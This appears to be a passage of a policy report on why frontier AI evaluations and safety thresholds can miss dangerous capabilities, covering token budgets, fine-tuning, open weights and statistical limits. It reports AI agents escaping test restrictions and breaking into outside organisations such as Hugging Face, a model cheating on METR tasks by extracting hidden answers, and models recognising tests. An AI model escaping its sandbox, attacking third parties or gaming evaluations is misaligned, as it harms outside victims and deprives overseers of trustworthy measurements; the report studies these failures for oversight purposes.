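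In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues more broadly against controls that apply at deployment. He says a company can cause harm without deploying anything dangerous, for example if poor security lets others steal its research discoveries. He also compares waiting for a dangerous deployment to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. He is criticizing a scheme in which outside auditors can halt development, and his objection applies more strongly to a policy that only the developer enforces.

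Some policies and laws do apply during this period. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards against misuse before deployment, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had to apply the second rule after concluding on 7 August 2026 that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical hacking ability. It then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, not only in training and evaluations. It also required its strictest security for work involving Astra, and eleven days later a significant number of workloads were still on hold because they didn't meet that standard.

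OpenAI stopped work that lacked the required safeguards, as an if-then commitment requires. But by the time the company had the evidence that triggered stricter rules, staff were already running Astra. A rule that applies during development can't take effect until someone suspects the model has the capability. A warning about a Critical danger is already late if it comes when the model is nearly finished.

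California's SB 53 requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 1.7 in three months, so the state could be reading about a noticeably weaker model than the one in use. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

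The EU code goes further on paper. Signatories promise to proceed with developing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and to keep assessing those risks throughout the model's life. At a minimum, they must carry out a full assessment before they put the model on the market, and another if they have reason to think their earlier justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. If the model is among their most capable on the market, they must also update their report on it at least every six months.

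Between full assessments, signatories may rely on the light evaluations, which don't have to meet the code's standards for model evaluations, including state-of-the-art elicitation. The tests most likely to come soon after a jump in ability are therefore also the most likely to understate it. A high score on a light test would still prompt a fuller one, and full elicitation at every checkpoint would be very expensive. The arrangement is reasonable if the light tests detect the jump early enough, but the code doesn't specify how early that is.

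Company documents written to satisfy these laws may add little on internal use. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays the critic Nathan Calvin's charge that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its main policy has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for such provisions in law. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants companies to assess the risks before they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators to be able to block either step.

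### Break-ins during tests in 2026

In 2026, AI agents caused harm outside their developers' systems while the developers were still testing them. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* lists four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, that have reported since July that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some of the models reached the internet and broke into websites, without significant consequences as of the end of November. The table gives the dates for five cases. "By" marks the latest date on which the company or the public could have first learned of the case.

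| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter the systems of three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's test of a Gemini model | May | By the time it was disclosed | July or later |
| OpenAI agents and a Medicare portal | June | By 25 September | By 25 September |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
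| An OpenAI agent gets past its internet restrictions | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | By 25 September |

The Hugging Face case is the best documented. OpenAI was running an internal benchmark of its agents' hacking ability. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the agents used a previously unknown flaw in an internal service to get onto the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached the benchmark's solutions, which were stored there. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

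More than 30 hours passed between the agents' escape and the breach of Hugging Face's systems, so there had been time to stop the breach. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The company has since replayed the incident with its expanded monitoring and says the system could have raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape. That estimate comes from simulating an attack OpenAI already understood, so a new kind of escape might take longer to spot. In the September incident, though, the monitoring flagged a real escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

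The other cases came to light more slowly. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, one of them internal, had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April. In the case of OpenAI and the portal for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, about three months passed between the event and the disclosure. Disclosure dates can't show how much of these delays came from failing to notice the events and how much from waiting to tell the public. Either way, outsiders who might have protected themselves had no warning for about as long as the interval between two scheduled tests.

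In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, Singer and colleagues treat events of this kind as evidence that once-hypothetical risks are now documented. These events are late discoveries of behaviour, which are related to late discoveries of capability but not the same. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability when its agents escaped, so it already took that ability seriously. It had not expected the agents to use it against a real company. Testing more often would not have helped, since the harm happened during a test.

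Even so, a break-in is also evidence of capability, and in one respect it is better evidence than a benchmark score, because the target was defending a real system. A developer that doesn't notice the break-in misses that evidence. Calvin complains about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best understood as a result of misconfiguration, not as a sign of misaligned goals, a position it later withdrew. Whatever the cause, Anthropic's models were able to get into the three organisations, and the public learned of it at least three months after the first of the tests.

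## Can a capability appear only after a model is released?

A released model can gain abilities without any further work by its developer. Other people can write better software around it, connect it to new tools, train it further or use more computing power on each task. Policy researchers call such a gain a post-deployment enhancement. Tests before release may have correctly found that the model lacked the ability with the techniques available then. Weak elicitation can also cause a test to miss an ability the model already had, and in practice the two cases are hard to tell apart.

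### Four ways to get more from a finished model

The easiest way to get new capabilities from a released model is to change the prompt, for example by asking the model to reason step by step. A more involved way is to run the model inside agent software, also called a scaffold. The simplest scaffolds run the model in a loop in which the model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. More elaborate scaffolds have several copies of the model propose actions and other copies rate them.

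New tools let a model do things it cannot do with text alone. A browser gives it current information, and researchers have already improved one system's chemical synthesis by connecting it to robotic laboratory equipment.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights by training it on a small set of extra examples. Customers can do this where the developer offers it as a service, and anyone who has the weights can do it without asking the developer.

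Finally, users can use more computing power on a task. They can let the model make one long attempt, which gives it time to find and correct its mistakes, or have it make many short attempts and keep the best.

### An early attempt at measurement

These gains are hard to compare, because ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a knowledge test may represent different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses them all in terms of training compute. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need an estimated compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, if a model with a browser does as well as a model without one that took five times the compute to train, the browser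 has a gain of 5.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of original training | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Agent software with planning and memory | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
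| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | 1 |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |

Most techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Davidson and colleagues put the compute for training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so 0.01 percent would be $5,000. A great many people could pay for the enhancement, not just the few companies that could pay for the training run.

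If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fivefold gain equals about eight months of progress on the benchmark in question, and a twentyfold gain equals about sixteen months. One good technique could have used up the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy in the area where it helped.

Davidson and colleagues say their individual estimates are shaky. They ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had reason to pick flattering benchmarks. A very high gain may also mean only that larger models do no better on that benchmark. Their figure for step-by-step reasoning comes from comparing a set of models whose largest member was undertrained for its size, and data from another model family gave a much lower estimate. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model trained to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many language benchmarks.

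So most gains are narrow, and they probably don't multiply when people combine them. A narrow gain disappoints ordinary users, but it may be enough to push a model past a capability threshold, even if it improves only the dangerous skill.

Davidson and colleagues concluded that evaluators should use the best enhancements available, treat the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, and start protective measures early. Anthropic's first policy already did something like this. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and the warning as reached once the model passed half the tasks.

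### What agent software and computing add now

Better agent software on its own seems to have added little by early 2026. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether METR's time horizons were too low because it used its own plain software instead of the companies' polished coding products. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7 percent of random resamplings of the data, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's software in only 14.5 percent. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

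Caution is warranted because the two products mostly serve people who check in on the work, while METR's agents work alone, and because METR adapted the products only roughly. A version of GPT-5 trained specially for Codex might also have done better, though the tester doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. Even a doubling would shorten a developer's warning by one doubling time.

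Giving a model more computing matters far more, at least for hacking. AISI and the security firm Irregular found that models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Older models gained less. AISI also gave the models software that condensed their earlier work so that they could keep track of a long task, and it could not say how much of the gain came from this software.

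AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July, reports the effect as time horizons, this time at 80 percent success. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. In the timing formula, a test at the smaller budget would have a g of 7. In the worked example, with a four-month doubling time, the required ratio would rise from 3.8 to about 27, and the warning for a forty-hour threshold would have to come when the measured horizon was an hour and a half. The trend over the past year's models was also about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget, so a developer that tests at a small budget will underestimate both the present ability and its growth.

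Long tasks need many tokens. AISI compared its hacking tasks with METR's software tasks and found that a task a person could do in a minute took an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task took billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed the twenty-hour simulated attack "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens.

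These gains do not appear on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind that work, cautions that a plateau partly reflects the test set-up, and that other tools might still bring larger gains.

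A larger token budget does not always make a model better at hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failed attempts at Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, but a substantially larger budget made a negligible difference. However, the experiments used 2.5 and 5 million tokens, far fewer than AISI's 50 million.

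More spending may also help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on the attack benchmark Cybench rose with spending, but on a benchmark of defensive investigation, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with about a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek models used. The defensive result compares different models on one benchmark, so it can't show that a given defender would gain nothing from a larger budget.

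### What further training adds

Fine-tuning can multiply a weak model's success rate at a dangerous task and still leave it weak. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3-14B, on synthetic examples of hacking raised its first-attempt success rate on one set of challenges from 2.0 to 7.7 percent.

A stronger case came in August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, released in June, and that "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai advertised "emergent cyber capabilities" in the announcement's title. If the company's account is right, about two months of further training brought out these capabilities in a model that outsiders had already tested. An amateur could not simply repeat the work, because Z.ai has the staff and computers of a leading developer,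 but another well-funded company or a government might be able to.

### A result with a date and a budget

Passing a test on release day shows only that the model did not reach the threshold with the tools, software and computing power used in the test. If any of these changes, the result is weaker evidence that the model is below the threshold. Suppose a policy set its threshold at ten-hour hacking tasks, and a developer evaluated one of the best models AISI has tested. With 2.5 million tokens, the model would score two hours, a fifth of the threshold, and pass. With 50 million tokens, it would exceed the threshold.

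An attacker could afford the larger token budget. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. Five attempts at the larger budget would cost about $50 on average and give an 83 percent chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent and a failed one doesn't alert the target.

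The high cost of longer tasks still offers some protection, but that protection will shrink as prices fall. AISI paid roughly $85 for 100 million tokens on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that rate, a billion tokens, enough for some work that takes a person weeks, would cost about $850. At the advertised price of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a weaker model, they would cost about $12. If a developer rules out a danger because an attack would cost too much, that conclusion depends on this year's prices.

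Estimating how long a release-day result will stay valid requires knowing how fast a fixed model improves. Davidson and colleagues listed that rate among the things researchers still had to measure. It probably varies a good deal. Older models gain less from large budgets, so a "safe" verdict on a weak model should last longer than one on a model close to the threshold.

Developers can check whether a released model has gained a capability by testing it again. Microsoft's tests and the EU code's updates, both required every six months, cover models after release. Anthropic's 2024 rule fitted this problem best because it counted improvements in elicitation as well as compute. The triggers that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted in 2025 depend mainly on the companies' own releases. If an outsider published a much better scaffold for an existing model, neither trigger would clearly apply.

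Rerunning the old test on the same model under the same conditions would achieve little, because the score would change only by chance. A useful retest adds the newest tools and software and tries larger budgets. AISI now tests at several budgets and checks whether larger ones still let a model solve harder tasks. A threshold that doesn't specify a budget is incomplete, because two evaluators could use different budgets and correctly reach opposite conclusions.

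A developer that keeps a model's weights private can monitor how customers use the model between retests and limit access if someone builds something dangerous with it. Davidson and colleagues argue that such monitoring would reduce the need for a wide buffer. Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026 because the US government acted on a reported way around its safeguards, not because monitoring had caught a customer building something dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method exposed nothing that weaker models could not do.

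### Open weights

Anybody can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot retest modified copies, monitor their use or take them back. Filters and account bans work only if the developer controls access, and refusals offer little protection. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

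The buffer for an open model therefore has to cover every gain anyone finds for as long as the model is worth using, because the developer cannot reverse the release. For a closed model, it only has to cover the gains that people might find before the next retest. Every user of an open model can also apply all four kinds of enhancement, including further training, which the developer of a closed model could refuse to sell.

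Open models also have advantages. People can run them privately and study them closely, and no company can withdraw them from a hospital or laboratory that depends on them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

So far, the strongest open models have been less capable than the strongest closed ones, which limits the danger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and AISI have both estimated the delay:

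| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month lag of open models corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the lag can look twice as long when measured by one developer's progress. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag closer to eight months.

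AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses AISI's own tasks, so it should be less open to that objection. It found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, on short hacking tasks. On long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

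However, AISI does not claim that open models will match the biggest recent jumps, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, on the same schedule. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. It then tested the newer Kimi K3 jointly with AISI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading models, and that its safeguards did not block exploit development or attacks.

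A model behind the frontier can still do damage. In an October 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 built working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

### When only one company honours a threshold

Suppose a company finds that its model has crossed a hacking threshold and builds the safeguards before releasing it. If an open model of similar ability appears four to seven months later without safeguards, anyone the company's filters have blocked can use that model instead, so the commitment has delayed misuse by a few months.

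AISI describes those months as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses. The time is most useful against hacking, where a software patch can take only days, and probably much less useful against biological weapons, where defences take longer to build. AISI also warns that its lag for hacking does not indicate the lag for other abilities.

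The company's caution may provide more time than the lag suggests if open developers learn from closed models. In one technique surveyed by Davidson and colleagues, a small model trained on a larger one's explanations roughly matched ChatGPT, which had taken about ten times the compute. Open developers cannot learn this way from a model that nobody outside the company can use, so withholding it might also slow their progress. How much they rely on learning from closed models is uncertain.

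Open releases can also weaken the thresholds of companies that honour them. If a policy measures danger by how much a model adds to what people can already get, each open release raises the baseline, and the next closed model appears to add less. The scale that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 for rating jailbreaks makes this kind of comparison in one of its four criteria, where a jailbreak scores low if widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same thing. That makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but in a capability threshold it would let the least careful developer lower everyone else's obligations. OpenAI avoids this problem for biology by using a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

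Z.ai, which made the Seoul promise under the name Zhipu AI, still had no framework in METR's index in December 2025. Six months later, its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking. Government review may not make up for a missing framework. The White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed frontier models for hacking risk, but The Next Web reports that they have not covered open models so far.

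## Why do evaluations miss capabilities a model already has?

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has the ability, but a failure may only reflect weak elicitation. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer that wants to release the model without new safeguards needs an upper bound, because it must show that the model is below the capability threshold.

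### Why a failed test proves little

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that even thorough testing gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. They say nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have brought out a model's best performance, so a model that fails a test might still pass it when someone tries a new technique.

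In one hacking benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. Google researchers then ran the same model inside better agent software, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. A developer with a threshold of 50 percent would have cleared the model after the first test, even though it already had the ability.

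The example dates from 2024, and agent software probably matters less now. Barnett and Thiergart guessed that developers would train later models for this kind of work, and that the models would then depend less on special software. METR's comparison of its plain loop with Claude Code and Codex fits that guess. Computing budgets now seem to leave a larger gap than agent software does. AISI, for example, found a sevenfold difference between small and large budgets on hacking tasks.

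A model may narrowly fail tests of each skill that a dangerous task requires and still complete the task, because it can learn from information it encounters along the way. Narrow failures should therefore reassure a developer much less than failures by a wide margin.

Errors also come from how testers ask questions and grade answers. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari reports on a November 2026 Anthropic paper about these errors. A model may refuse a request at first but provide the information after several follow-up questions, so a test that asks only once can miss it. Many tests also use another AI model as the judge, which may overlook harmful information. The paper is mostly about how models behave, not what they can do, but a judge that overlooks a correct dangerous answer also makes the model look less capable.

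Models also increasingly recognise that they are being tested. For example, METR (2026) saw OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. Models that recognise a test may behave differently during it.

Better testing techniques don't help find a danger that nobody thought to test for. For example, Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model also trained on genomic data that spots biological threats people have missed.

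### Testers and attackers

Barnett and Thiergart think testing is still useful for assessing misuse by people. For that purpose, testers only have to find everything an attacker could get a model to do, not everything it can do. If skilled testers can't get useful help with a weapon from a model, an amateur probably can't either. Testers can also have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model that was never trained to refuse, or the chance to fine-tune it for the dangerous task.

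Evaluators keep these advantages only while the weights are secure, since a thief could do the same things with them. The advantages are also smaller against stronger attackers. Evaluators can probably outdo someone with a college education and $50,000, the person in Karnofsky's example, but they may not match a government. Outsiders can't easily judge how good a government's hackers or weapons scientists are, because that information is secret. For now this may not matter much, since a capable state might find it easier to do the work itself than to get a model to do it. That changes once a state can use models to do something it cannot do alone, or can do only with far more resources.

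If the worry is that a model will act harmfully on its own, testers would have to be better than the model at finding its abilities, because it might use some that no human evaluator has found. It is therefore harder to show that a model is below a threshold for sabotage or automated AI research than below one for helping amateurs, even with the same quality of testing.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can show the latest point at which a developer must act, but that nobody should rely on them for warning before a catastrophe. They want red lines set much lower than would be necessary if tests were accurate. In the timing condition, that means assuming a large g, the factor by which a test understates the model's capabilities, without being able to measure it.

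### Ruling out with easier tasks

When evaluators conclude that a model is safe enough, it is usually because the model struggles with tests much easier than the tasks that would make it dangerous. That conclusion can hold even if the evaluators missed much of the model's ability.

METR made such a judgement in November 2025 about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR considered the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones with respect to automated AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside anyone's control. METR also took into account that OpenAI had made no critical change to the model's design, training incentives, tools or access.

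If the danger begins at tasks of 160 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, the test would have to have understated the model's ability by a factor of 27, even starting from the top of METR's range. Correcting for AISI's sevenfold gap would bring the model only to about 41 hours, and the true correction may be smaller because METR checks whether the models it tests had enough tokens. The conclusion would therefore hold even if the testing were far off, and Barnett and Thiergart's objection is much weaker in such a case.

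The same allowance for error leaves less room as models improve. A sevenfold allowance left plenty in November 2025 but would have left none three months later. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval up to 66 hours. Multiplied by seven, those figures become 84 and 462 hours.

The argument also assumes that tasks harder for people are harder for models, which is only partly true. METR reports that on tasks that took human experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A dangerous capability that depends mostly on tasks models do well could arrive earlier than the tests suggest.

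*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes replacing loosely worded thresholds with a standard list of precursory capabilities, the component skills that make up a dangerous ability. Such a list would make it easier to check an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a model missing a necessary component can't carry out the whole task on its own. But a human accomplice or an outside tool might supply the missing component.

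A component of a dangerous ability can serve as an early warning only if it appears before the full ability does. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a single improvement, such as a better way of eliciting a model's abilities, could bring out both together. The developer would then get its warning only when the model reached the threshold, however wide a buffer the developer had planned.

### How many attempts are enough

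Even with perfect elicitation, testers can miss an ability through bad luck, because models don't succeed every time. If a model completes a task with probability p, it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate that is still plausible after n failures, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is the p for which this probability falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

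| Attempts, all failed | Highest true success rate still plausible | Chance of seeing at least one success if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 6% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | over 99.99% |

A model that succeeds at a task one time in four can still fail ten times in a row, so an evaluation can miss a capability the model has. METR runs each task six times and combines the results of many tasks, so its time horizons don't depend on any one task. But the third of tasks that GPT-5 failed in every attempt probably includes some that it would occasionally complete.

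Small samples can also make progress look more sudden than it is. A model that completes a simulated attack one time in ten has a 35 percent chance of failing ten attempts in a row. A newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed the simulated attack "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. If AISI gave earlier models about ten attempts at it, one of them may already have been able to complete it occasionally.

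Low success rates matter most where attempts are cheap. At AISI's average cost of $10 a run, a thousand attempts would cost an attacker $10,000, and a single success may be enough. A tester needs about 300 attempts at every task, fifty times as many as METR makes, to show that a model's success rate is below 1 percent. A 1 percent success rate is less worrying if each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory or alerts the target.

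Extra attempts reduce only the error that comes from chance. A thousand runs of GPT-4 Turbo with the original software would have given a precise estimate close to 5 percent, even though the model could have exploited 71 percent with better software. The confidence intervals that developers report normally account for chance but not for weak elicitation, which may be the larger source of error.

### Tests that models have outgrown

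A tester can argue that a model lacks an ability only if the model fails at something. Once models pass nearly every task, one slightly beyond the hardest task gets the same score as one far beyond the threshold. A developer can still treat a high score as a warning, but the test can no longer show that the warning is false.

METR's software tasks were close to saturation when it began warning about measurements above 16 hours. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. Even a model that completed all five could have a true success rate as low as 55 percent on tasks of that length, by the same kind of calculation as above, and there would be no direct evidence about much longer tasks. METR said the tasks could still identify a model much more capable than the best ones then known. A saturated test may therefore reveal a very large jump in capability but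 miss the smaller steps that a warning level depends on.

Near the ceiling, results also depend more on how researchers analyse them. When METR corrected one mistake in its statistical model, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of earlier models changed less. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined METR's practice of treating the time people need for a task as exactly known. Errors in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

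Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis. If the post is right, METR's data are much better for measuring how fast models improve than for measuring how capable a given model is, and whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on how capable it is. With a doubling time of four months, underestimating a model by a factor of 2.3 gives a developer almost five months less warning.

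In June 2026, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol ran into a further difficulty. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a flaw in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR got three very different results depending on how it scored these attempts:

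| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first result puts the model below the forty-hour threshold in the worked example, and the other two put it above. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success probably overstates that ability, since finding the answer key doesn't show that a model could do the work without one. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

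METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It therefore did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's policy. This judgement was reasonable, but the same evidence would be weak for a model that departs from the trend, which is the case that matters most. OpenAI, which developed the model, also supplied some of the scores.

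Longer and harder tasks remove the ceiling, but each one takes more time to build and run, so samples are smaller. When METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used five difficult tasks and had access to the model for ten business days. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

Models are nearing the maximum score on other tests too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an online post, measures the length of task that OpenAI's Astra model can complete without first writing out its reasoning. This matters for safety because the people and software that monitor a model often read its written reasoning. Astra scored so close to the maximum that the estimate ranges from 8 minutes to an hour. The same team had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028, so even the low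 end puts Astra ahead of that forecast.

### When tests overstate the danger

The errors described so far mostly make a model look safer than it is. Tests can also exaggerate a danger, because answering questions about a task is different from helping a person do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that is the largest published attempt to measure this difference in biology. The trial comes close to the test that Karnofsky called most informative, but it uses laboratory tasks of comparable difficulty instead of a weapon.

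The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters switched off. All participants had received four hours of training in using such models. Over eight weeks, they worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who marked the results didn't know who had used AI.

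The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. At the time, models already outperformed experts on written biology benchmarks.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Benchmarks often use questions that experts have written in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. In the trial, models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The participants also used the models unevenly, and 40 percent never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

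The trial is weak evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Far fewer finished in both groups, so the trial could detect only very large effects. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few finishers would have found a significant difference only about 36 percent of the time. The AI group did better at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent) and got further through almost every stage of the work. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. They ran that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less reliable than the main result.

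A company whose threshold is "significant" help to novices could read these figures either way, since a 1.4-fold increase may not count as significant but a 2.6-fold increase probably would. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since better models, special laboratory software and more practised users could all increase the effect.

A similar gap exists in AI research, where tests and real use are easier to compare. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents completed, without help, 79 percent of real research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running models. A benchmark made up mostly of monitoring tasks would greatly exaggerate how much of the job the agents can do, and one made up of coding tasks would understate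 it.

Trials with real people could correct both kinds of error, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues began theirs in June 2025 and published it in February 2026, almost eight months later. GPT-5 came out during the trial, so participants had that model for only about the last two weeks. If a developer waited eight months for such evidence while abilities doubled every four months, its models would be four times as capable by the time it could decide.

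## What have companies done when they could not rule a capability out?

In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under its stricter safeguards, although tests had neither proved nor disproved that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI did the same with one of its models two months later, and has since done so for hacking as well as biology. The companies explain their reasons mostly in system cards, the documents they publish with a model to describe its tests and risks.

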